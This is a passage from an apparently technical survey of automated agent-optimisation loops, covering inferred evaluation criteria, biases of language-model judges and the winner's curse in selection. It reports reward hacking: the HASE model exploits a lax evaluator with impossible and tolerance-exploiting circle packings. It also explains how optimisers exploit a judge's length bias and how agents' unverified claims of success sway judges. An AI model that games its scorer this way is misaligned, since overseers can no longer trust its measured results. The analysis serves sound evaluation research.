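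AutoMetrics also used inferred criteria to steer an optimisation loop. The agent handled airline customer service in τ-bench, a benchmark that can check whether the agent completed each task. AutoMetrics produced three criteria from the true results of 200 runs, eight on each of 25 tasks. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, then used those criteria as its fitness signal. Success on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when GEPA used the true results directly. The margins of error, 6 and 11 points, are too wide to show that either signal was better.

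This is encouraging, but the criteria came from 200 correct verdicts. The experiment shows that learned criteria can stand in for an existing measure of success, and market reports have no such measure. AutoMetrics also picked two more criteria but dropped them because their weights were negative. Ryan and colleagues warn that criteria learned from a few tasks may reflect quirks of those tasks, and they want experts in the field to review the list.

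### Criteria from comments and failures

A comment such as "don't click a disabled button again" contains more information than a thumbs down. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) turns such comments into criteria. One model splits each comment into points and links each point to the behaviour it refers to. A second model groups similar behaviours into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge then marks each run as good, bad or not applicable on every criterion.

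The "coverage" of a set of criteria is the share of points in people's comments that match one of the judge's marks. The best sets covered 88% on two collections of web-browsing tasks but only 60% on social role-play, so 40% of the points people raised there were missing or misjudged. Five of the paper's authors supplied most of the comments, and users supplied them for only one dataset.

Criteria drawn from comments can't cover what the commenters don't notice. On one of the web-browsing benchmarks, earlier researchers had attributed 25% of failures to the agent misreading what was on the screen. AutoLibra found no criterion for this because it works from a text record of the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a client who reads a polished market report won't complain about a growth figure she doesn't know is invented, so no criterion will cover it.

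Zhu and colleagues also add criteria as the agent changes. They tried this on Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player wins by rewriting the rules. Early comments led to criteria such as recognising what counts as winning. After two of the authors improved the prompts, the agent began to fail in new ways. Later rounds kept the existing definitions unchanged and added criteria such as doing subtasks in the right order.

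This still took 18 newly annotated runs per round. More generally, a run counts as a failure only by some standard. Zhang and colleagues' loop groups failed runs without help, but tests had already determined which runs failed.

### Revising the evaluator with the agent

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with HASE, a system in which a small model solves tasks and can also edit the program that scores its solutions. Unlike the loops described so far, HASE also trains the model's weights. Because the model could make the scoring easier, HASE periodically compares the editable evaluator with an outside evaluator that the model can't change. When the two disagree about a solution, HASE stores it as a test case. It accepts a new version of the evaluator only if that version gets more of the stored cases right and doesn't break cases it must keep handling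 correctly.

One task was to pack circles into a square. The first evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square, so the model submitted an impossible packing that scored 35.46. The outside evaluator gave it 0. HASE added the missing checks, and the next valid packing scored 2.607. The model then exploited the tolerance for overlaps, which was $10^{-8}$ instead of the required $10^{-12}$. HASE corrected the tolerance, and the final packing scored 2.636, matching the best result that Luo, Huang and colleagues cite.

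Here the human judgement is in the outside evaluator, which contains the rules of the puzzle. In their experiments on financial trading signals, the researchers left the scoring program unchanged because they consider such programs too complex or risky to repair automatically.

In market research, an analyst could act as the outside evaluator by checking a few reports each round. Any report that the judge scores highly but the analyst rejects becomes a test case for the next rubric. But the revised rubric would be reliable only for the kinds of fault the analyst had already found.

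### Testing criteria before the loop uses them

Most of these weaknesses can show up before the loop starts. The five headings from the market-research comparison can serve as an example.

Criteria should separate good work from bad. Suppose analysts have approved ten old reports and rejected ten. Pairing each approved report with each rejected one gives 100 pairs, and the approved report should score higher in far more than 50 of them. For pass-or-fail checks, EvalGen reports the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. Both are necessary because a check that fails everything catches every bad output. The rejected reports should include some that are well written but wrong, because otherwise criteria that reward only fluent prose could pass this test.

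The scores should also be stable. The builder can score one report several times, then score a reworded copy. Ryan and colleagues measure the effect of rewording on $N$ outputs as

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i - s_i'\right|$$

where $s_i$ is the original's score and $s_i'$ is the score of a version that differs in wording but not in quality. A criterion that gives every report 0.9 is perfectly stable and completely useless, so this result means little unless the criteria also separate good reports from bad. And if the same report scores anywhere from 0.80 to 0.88, a candidate that scores 0.03 higher hasn't shown much.

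A builder can easily count one quality several times under different names. To check, the builder can add five markets to the two-market report, with a thin paragraph on each, and see which scores rise. Judging by the reasons in the published comparison, scores under nearly all five headings would rise, so averaging them would give most of the weight to the number of markets.

Regression doesn't necessarily solve this. In the simplest form of the method that Ryan and colleagues use, the weights are

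$$w \propto X^{\top}y$$

where $X$ holds the standardised scores on each criterion and $y$ the human ratings. Each weight depends only on how that criterion varies with the ratings, whatever the other criteria measure. Two copies of one criterion therefore get equal weights and together count double.

Zhu and colleagues try to avoid duplicates by choosing sets with low "redundancy", the share of the judge's marks that match nothing in people's comments. A duplicate raises redundancy because a comment matches only one of the two copies, but so does a valid criterion that nobody commented on. This method could easily drop "Every source exists", because clients rarely check sources.

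A harder test is whether the scores predict a later outcome. In the code-completion data, the outcome was whether a programmer accepted the suggested code, and scores on the inferred criteria had a $\tau$ of only 0.145 with acceptance. Scores on AutoLibra's criteria rose with success, but much faster. Over three rounds of Baba Is AI, the average score rose by 41 points, from 15.8 to 56.7, while the success rate rose by 19, from 33.3% to 52.7%. When Zhu and colleagues used their criteria to select training examples for a web-browsing model, the scores rose by 24 points and the success rate by 5. Someone who looked only at the scores would have greatly overestimated the improvement. For market research, a company could score old reports and compare the scores with what became of the recommendations.

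Finally, the builder can damage a good report on purpose. Deleting its only paragraph on import tariffs should lower the score, and so should changing a growth rate from 4% to 14%. Under the five headings, the false growth rate probably wouldn't lower the score, because the report would still cover the same markets in the same detail. The deletion might not lower it either, since nothing in the remaining text would show that a paragraph was missing.

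Ryan and colleagues automated a test of this kind by using a language model to generate ways to make outputs worse. Their inferred criteria gave the damaged version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. But because a language model generated the faults, a judge built on a similar model may be unusually good at spotting them. Someone who knows the field should choose at least some of the omissions.

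### Changing the criteria during a run

If people revise their criteria as they read, a long run will probably need new criteria at some point. Scores under the old criteria then can't be compared with scores under the new ones. In the circle-packing task, the best score fell from 35.46 to 2.607 after the first repair, although the agent had gone from an impossible packing to a valid one. A loop that kept 35.46 as the score to beat would have rejected every valid packing.

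The solution is to score the old candidates again. Write $S_1$ for the score under the old criteria and $S_2$ for the score under the new ones. The apparent change between an old candidate and a new one has two parts:

$$S_2(\text{new}) - S_1(\text{old}) = \underbrace{S_2(\text{new}) - S_2(\text{old})}_{\text{change in the output}} + \underbrace{S_2(\text{old}) - S_1(\text{old})}_{\text{change in the criteria}}$$

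Suppose the old market-research agent scores 0.90 on the five headings. The builder then adds a check on facts, and under the new criteria the old agent scores 0.60 and a new candidate scores 0.78. The new candidate is better by 0.18. Comparing its score with the old agent's original 0.90 would instead show a loss of 0.12, because that comparison includes the 0.30 drop caused by the stricter criteria.

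Rescoring takes little compute if the loop has stored every output, since only the judge has to run again. The loop should also save the web pages behind each report, because they are needed to check facts and the live versions may have changed. Rejected candidates are worth rescoring too, since a careful two-market report that lost under the old headings might win under the new ones.

Zhu and colleagues keep the old definitions fixed, which allows comparison on each old criterion but not on the overall average, because the average now includes new criteria. Changing the judge model can have the same effect as adding criteria. Ryan and colleagues found that measures built with one model worked less well when another model applied them, and recommend rebuilding them.

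In Yuksel and Sawaf's supply-chain case, the final outputs exceeded "the refined evaluation criteria", which suggests the criteria had changed during optimisation. Their algorithm, as printed, has no step that rescores the old output.

### Feedback for the optimiser

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, studied how much evidence from earlier runs the optimiser should receive. They cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation, and suspect hidden choices like this one are part of the reason.

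More feedback didn't reliably improve results. Across eight Atari games, an optimiser that revised the playing program after every step did better on four, and one that received a longer stretch of play before revising did better on the other four. Another test, on difficult language puzzles, varied the number of examples per revision while keeping the number of revisions the same. Accuracy on new film-recommendation questions was 88.9% with one example, 68.3% with three and 81.0% with five. On questions about causes, accuracy rose with the number of examples, from 37.5% to 40.8% and then 53.1%.

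Nie and colleagues then optimised a harness for command-line tasks, using five tasks per revision. The resulting harness solved 47% of test tasks when the optimiser received a tenth of each trace, 80% when it received half and 40% when it received the whole trace. These figures are rough because they come from one run on each of 15 tasks. Still, they complicate Lee and colleagues' finding that raw traces are far more useful than scores or summaries. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' optimiser was a coding agent that could search the files for what it needed, whereas Nie and colleagues put the traces directly into a single request.

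Long traces also leave less room for examples. If the optimiser receives $B$ tasks and $L$ steps of each, the request takes up roughly

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}L)$$

tokens, where the three costs are those of the harness code, one task description and one step. Suppose the market-research harness takes 10,000 tokens, a brief 1,000 and a step 2,000, because web pages are long. A request of 100,000 tokens then has room for four steps from each of ten briefs, or 22 steps from each of two.

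Nie and colleagues propose setting $L$ to about two-thirds of $c_{\text{task}}/c_{\text{step}}$. They worked out this rule on the command-line tasks. When they applied it to software engineering, it came within 0.008 of the best score they had found at every request size. But for the market-research agent, the rule sets $L$ to a third of a step, so it doesn't suit agents with short briefs and long web pages.

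The study did not test different ways of wording the feedback, although the engineers had put a good deal of advice into it. They wrote messages to the optimiser suggesting better paddle positioning when the Pong program was losing and better data preparation when a prediction program did badly, and they set the scores that triggered these messages. The equivalent for market research would be an instruction to check growth figures against a second source. Whoever wrote it would be adding a criterion to the loop, even if the rubric never mentioned accuracy.

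## Can a language model judge steer the loop?

Once a loop has its criteria, a judge usually has to apply them to every report. The judge can be wrong about individual reports and still be useful, as long as better candidates get higher scores and continue to do so after an optimiser has spent many rounds searching for anything that raises the score.

### Three ways to judge

A judge can score one output, compare two, or check a rubric item by item.

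To score one output, the judge receives the brief, the report and a rubric, and returns a score such as 4 out of 5. The score can also depend on details of the request. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of the rubric and the score labels had some effect on the results, and that the score attached to a reference answer had a large effect.

To compare two reports, the judge receives both and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. This suits a loop that only has to determine whether a candidate beats the current version. The verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is, and each new candidate needs new comparisons. The order of the two reports can also affect the verdict.

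A judge checking a rubric item by item answers a narrow question about each criterion, either all in one request or each in a separate request. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers. People had already picked the better answer, or a tie, on each of five criteria. Separate requests made almost no difference when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate requests lowered their average score for matching people's verdicts by 3.0 points out of 100.

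### Measuring agreement with people

The usual test of a judge is to compare its scores with people's scores for the same outputs. If $s_i$ is the judge's score for output $i$ and $y_i$ is the human score, exact agreement (EM, for "exact match") is the share of outputs on which the two are equal, and mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between them:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i - y_i|$$

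Neither exact agreement nor average error quite measures what a loop needs, which is a judge that ranks outputs as people do. Suppose people give four market reports 2, 3, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge that gives every report a 3 has an exact agreement of 50% and an average error of 0.5. A judge that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 looks much worse, with an exact agreement of 0% and an average error of 1. Yet only the second judge puts the reports in the right order.

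Pass-or-fail verdicts have a different problem. Suppose people and a judge both check 100 reports:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| People fail | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 reports, but the judge caught only two of the eight bad ones. A judge that passed every report would agree on 92.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

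$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated but each side kept its own pass rate. In the table, $p_e$ is $0.92 \times 0.94 + 0.08 \times 0.06$, or 0.87, so kappa is only 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything.

The table is close to real results. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Human experts found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

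Kappa can be too low when nearly all outputs get the same rating. In one comparison in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns summaries of court decisions, the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports alternatives, including PABAK. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement. The weak judge in the table scores 0.80 on it, so PABAK hides the same fault as raw agreement does.

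*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of good outputs that the judge passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails. For the results in the table, this average is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second share is especially important when the loop already produces mostly acceptable reports.

### Length, order, self-preference and leniency

People tend to prefer longer answers, and language model judges do so more strongly. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did in 60.2%. When the answers were of similar length, there was no real difference between judges and people. When one was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, reports a preference for length of 17.3% among judges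 and 12.9% among people.

Longer answers usually contain more material, so these comparisons can't separate a preference for length from a preference for content. Padding experiments can, because they add words without adding content. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, added redundant phrases to one of them, and counted the verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same request twice. Padding the worse answer changed 16 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, but at most 3 in 100 for five judges from 2026. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 in 100 for the 2026 judges, so they seem to penalise redundant text.

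The length problem may still remain. Seven thinly researched markets are not padding in this sense, because each adds new material, and a judge that penalises repetition may still reward a report for covering more ground. The difference between the two studies may also be partly because most of the judges in the PRIMEAPE study are older models.

The order of the answers affects verdicts much less than it used to. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 21%, not counting random changes. None of the 2026 judges changed more than 6%. Order still affects smaller or weaker models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a swap changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. A builder can deal with this by having the judge compare each pair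 in both orders and counting a win only if the same report wins both times.

Judges also tend to favour the output of their own model or its relatives. Mikhailov and colleagues found this in nine of the twelve combinations they could test, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini favoured its own but not those of GPT-4. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to medical questions, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

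Leniency is the tendency to score too high or pass too much. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judges scored merchant risk assessments 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment-industry experts did, and 0.43 points higher when the judges didn't know which model had written each assessment. Judges also differ from each other. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of how safely chatbots handle psychological topics, Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, GPT-5 gave 4.05 and Claude gave 3.67.

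Leniency can look like self-preference. In the same study, Gemini scored its own family's replies about a point higher than the other two judges did. But its average score across all replies was also 0.7 points above the other judges' mean, so perhaps only a third of the gap comes from favouring its own family. No people rated these replies, so the true scores are unknown.

Judges of agents can be too lenient because they trust the agent's own account of its work. *OSReward* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Two-thirds of their errors were accepting an unfinished task, which was also every judge's most common error. Their verdicts depended much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. A judge might likewise favour a market-research agent's reports if they end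 with "all figures verified".

Tone also affects verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues had one answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges changed 29% to 38% of their verdicts, more than for almost any other change. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so some of this effect may not be bias.

Telling judges to ignore presentation has limited effect. All the judges in that experiment already had instructions to ignore order and length. According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, strong instructions to disregard presentation can make a judge more likely to choose neither answer, which leaves the loop no basis for selecting one.

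Voting helps less than one might expect, because judges make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28), and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a panel of 14 judges caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback when any four could veto a piece of feedback, compared with 19.2% by majority vote. But the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

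### Which biases an optimiser can exploit

A judge's score can be written as the output's true quality, plus bias, plus random error:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

The bias can in turn have a constant part $a$, which is the same for every output, and a part that depends on some feature of the output. If that feature is length, $\ell$, then

$$b = a + \beta\ell$$

where $\beta$ is the number of points the judge gives for each extra unit of length, beyond what the extra material is worth. When the loop compares a new candidate with the old one, it uses the difference between their scores:

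$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} = (q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) + \beta(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}) + (\varepsilon_{\text{new}} - \varepsilon_{\text{old}})$$

The constant $a$ has disappeared. A judge that gives every report 0.10 too much will rank them exactly as an unbiased judge would.

A judge's bias towards longer reports does not cancel out when two agents are compared, because the optimiser can change the length. Suppose the judge adds 0.10 to every score and another 0.05 for each thousand words. The old agent writes reports of 2,000 words with a true quality of 0.70, and a new candidate writes 4,000 words with a true quality of 0.66. Leaving out random error, the old agent scores 0.90 and the new one 0.96, so the loop keeps the worse agent. One sentence in a prompt is enough to double the length of a report, whereas improving the research is hard. An optimiser that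 tries many edits will therefore tend to find the length bias even if its instructions don't mention length. Wahi saw an optimiser do something similar with a judge's preference for certain words.

*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a similar regression to estimate how much judges favour their own models. Adding a term for length hardly changed the estimates, which suggests that answer length alone doesn't explain self-preference. In most loops that revise a harness, self-preference probably does little harm, since every candidate runs on the same model and gets roughly the same bonus. It would matter if a candidate could send its draft to the judge's own model for rewriting.

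If the loop randomises the order in which the judge sees the candidates, the optimiser can't exploit the judge's bias towards one position. That bias then only adds random error, which shrinks as the loop averages over more briefs. A length bias doesn't shrink, because it favours the longer candidate on every brief.

A judge with no average bias can still be unsafe to optimise against. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the most accurate of five judges, GPT-5.4, scored answers only 1.12 percentage points too low on average, but its scores typically differed from the human expert's by 10.21 points. Some of that difference may be random, but some may come from scoring one kind of answer too generously and another too harshly. Those errors cancel out in the average, but an optimiser could still exploit them.

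Constant leniency can lift a poor report over a hard threshold, such as a minimum of 0.5 for actionability. It can also raise scores until the best reports all get 5 out of 5. And it means that a reported score of 0.9 doesn't show how good the reports are.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, leniency weakens the signal even if it leaves the ranking intact. Jain and colleagues write the share of outputs that a judge passes as

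$$P = g\,v^{+} + (1-g)(1-v^{-})$$

where $g$ is the share that is really good, $v^{+}$ is the share of good outputs that the judge passes and $v^{-}$ is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If $g$ changes, $P$ changes by only $v^{+} + v^{-} - 1$ times as much. For a judge that passes 96% of good outputs and fails 25% of bad ones, that factor is 0.21. An agent whose share of good reports rises from 70% to 80% would see its pass rate rise only from 89.7% to 91.8%. With twenty briefs, such a change is smaller than a single report.

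This calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for every agent, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Comparing the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores across groups of outputs is one way to check whether leniency is constant. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge scored texts written with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and texts written with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

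Three of Wahi's examples suggest that the judge's leniency often varies. The judge gave a software package 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, although the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The human expert gave it 1. A component with a similar leak got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. A third piece of code contained passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 and called the error handling "defensive". In the first case at least, the code looked tidy, so the leniency may depend on polish, which an optimiser can easily add to a market report.

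### Six attempts to fix a judge

Wahi tried to improve this judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5, and he compared its ratings with reference scores over six rounds. The repository counts below follow from his percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories matched | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
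| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric never raised exact agreement above its starting level, even though two of them targeted faults that the judge had missed. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the judge's answer, so that the reasons came before the score instead of after it. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasons it writes can affect the score only if they come first.

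Wahi concludes that rubric text is only advice, which a judge may ignore, whereas the order of the answer is a constraint. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The sixth round matched five more repositories than the fifth and three more than the first, but each of these rounds was run only once.

Other results also cast doubt on whether asking for reasons helps in general. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking for reasons before each verdict, compared with not asking for any, raised the judges' average score by 1.4 points when they handled all criteria in one request but lowered it by 1.5 when they handled each criterion separately. Even with a single request, six of the nine more reliable judges got worse. Wahi tested something slightly different, whether reasons should come before or after the score. Reasons may do little good in themselves but still belong before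 the score if the judge has to write them anyway.

A judge's convincing explanations are also very weak evidence that its verdicts are right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people some of the judges' reasons without the answers and asked which verdict the reasons supported. When the judge was wrong, people picked its wrong verdict 87% of the time.

Wahi had tuned the judge's prompt on a subset of 15 repositories, where it reached 80% exact agreement. On all 54, the same prompt reached 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%, so testing it only on the tuning repositories would have made it look about twice as reliable as it was on the rest.

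Overfitting is the natural explanation for the drop, but part of the drop could come from the change in the source of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. For the other 39, Wahi used a model that he had tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The six-round table has the same weakness, because most of it measures how well one model agrees with another.

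Wahi acknowledges that his paper is a single-author field report on private systems that nobody else can run, and that all its agents and judges come from one family of models. The paper is good evidence that rewriting a rubric can fail to fix a judge, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

### Why use a judge at all

A program can check whether a source link opens and count the markets in a report, but it can't tell whether the source supports the sentence that cites it or whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. Wahi wants mechanical checks to overrule language model judges wherever the two conflict, but still calls judges the only scalable way to assess meaning.

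People can assess meaning too, but slowly. The annotators employed by Mikhailov and colleagues took 12 minutes on average to compare two short chatbot answers and write down their reasons. They earned $25 an hour, so each comparison cost about $5. The 2026 language model judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand comparisons. A search that tries 60 candidates on 20 briefs produces 1,200 reports. A person would need 240 hours to read them at 12 minutes each, and a market report takes longer to read than a chatbot answer.

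On some tasks, judges are also reasonably accurate. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven specific criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Their kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. Agreement for individual judges ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across criteria, so a builder could use judges for the criteria they assess reliably and have people check the rest.

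Judges have improved as well. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced an answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its correct conclusion, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in 35 of 100 cases, while the 2026 judges failed in only 2 to 10. The nonsense was blatant, with unicorn horns and parallel universes in the arithmetic. A market report is more likely to contain a growth rate that is slightly too high, taken from a respectable-looking source, and a judge can't spot that from the text alone.

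For the market-research agent, a judge is probably good enough to reject reports that ignore the brief or contradict themselves. It is less suited to choosing between two competent reports that differ in length, tone or number of markets, and that choice comes up more often as the candidates improve. The builder can at least compare reports of similar length, or use a sample scored by people to estimate how much the judge favours length and subtract that from its scores.

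## How much of a measured gain is chance?

Even an unbiased judge scores some reports a little too high and others a little too low. The agent also adds randomness, because a language model can write a different report each time it gets the same brief. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck. If it scored twenty identical copies of the market-research agent, one copy would still come first, and its entire lead would be due to chance.

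### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and under simple assumptions they can calculate its size. Suppose the candidates' true quality $q$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$. Each candidate's score is $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $q$ and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$.

The best prediction of quality from the score takes some fraction $h^2$ of the score's distance from the mean. The right fraction leaves a remainder, $(q-\mu) - h^2(s-\mu)$, that has no correlation with the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of $q$ and $s$ is $\sigma_q^2$, and the variance of $s$ is $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$. The fraction is therefore

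$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With normal distributions, no correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + h^2(s - \mu)$$

Because the loop picks its winner from the scores alone, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average, the variance in quality divided by the total variance in scores. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, identify this as the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

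Suppose there are 20 candidates, with a standard deviation of 2 points for quality and 4 for error. The real share is $4/(4+16)$, or a fifth. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.47 points, and the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 8.4 points above the average candidate, but only a fifth of that lead, about 1.7 points, comes from better quality.

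A longer search raises the measured score much faster than it improves the agent. With 100 candidates, the winner would score 11.2 points above average but would really be 2.2 points better.

The average candidate may also be worse than the company's current version. If it is 3 points worse, the winner of the twenty will appear 5.4 points better than the current version but actually be 1.3 points worse. Harmful edits seem to be common. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the version they would have replaced, depending on the model and task.

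A loop can accept a harmful edit by chance even when it tests only one candidate per round. Suppose an edit makes the agent 4 points worse, and the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points. The edit will still appear to be an improvement about one time in six, and the loop will accept it. In those cases, the loop will record a gain of 2.1 points on average.

An overstated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, distinguishes picking the best option from estimating its value accurately. Someone who only wants the best option doesn't need an accurate estimate, as long as they pick the right one. In the example with 20 candidates, the best candidate would truly be about 3.7 points above average, and the company loses about 2 points of quality by choosing on noisy scores, whereas the loop overstates its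 winner's score by 6.7 points.

The formula assumes normal distributions, the same spread of error for every candidate, and tasks that no earlier decision has used. It also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is wrong when they all run on the same briefs. An unusually easy set of briefs raises all twenty scores together, so only the error that the candidates don't share affects their ranking. If they shared half of the error variance in the example, the real part of the lead would rise from a fifth to a third, and the winner would be 2.2 points better than average.

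Hu and Tang found that candidates in the same round shared roughly half of the error variance in their measured gains, partly because the loop compares them all with the same current version. If that version scored low by chance on the chosen tasks, every candidate looks better than it is.

### The curse in real loops

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 extra tasks, which let them test the formula. When they selected winners on 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winner's apparent lead was real, depending on the model and task. The formula, adjusted for shared error, predicted the real share with an average error of 0.064 across all the set sizes they tried. Replacing the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034, because a few rewrites were disastrous, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for.

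In a larger follow-up study, whose design was fixed in advance, each loop tried four rewrites per round for 20 rounds and reused the same selection tasks throughout. With 16 selection tasks, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the held-out tasks. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The same thing happened with GEPA, the established prompt optimiser. Hu and Tang gave it a budget of 1,000 evaluations and compared the gain on its own validation tasks with the gain on 600 held-out tasks:

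| Task | Validation tasks | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Classifying bank customers' messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The larger validation set made the reported gain far more accurate but did not make GEPA's prompts better. Scoring each candidate on only 16 tasks allowed about ten times as many attempts at a better prompt within the same budget. The larger set did help in other cases. For example, one of Hu and Tang's own loops gained 24.2 held-out points on question classification with 256 selection tasks and 13.7 with 16.

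### The sampling error of a pass rate

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks the agent might meet, so its pass rate has a sampling error. For a true pass rate $p$ and $n$ independent tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Researchers often test harness optimisers on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/89}$, or about 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 80%. A rise from 70% to 74% is smaller than one standard error.

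Running the same harness again also changes the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for GPT-5.4 mini with the unmodified starting harness, 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in another, presumably from separate runs. Each score is already an average of two runs. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

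The formula also requires independent results, and five reports on the same brief, or on five briefs from the same client, are not independent. The same paper cites work in which allowing for such groups more than tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

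### Pairing and repetition

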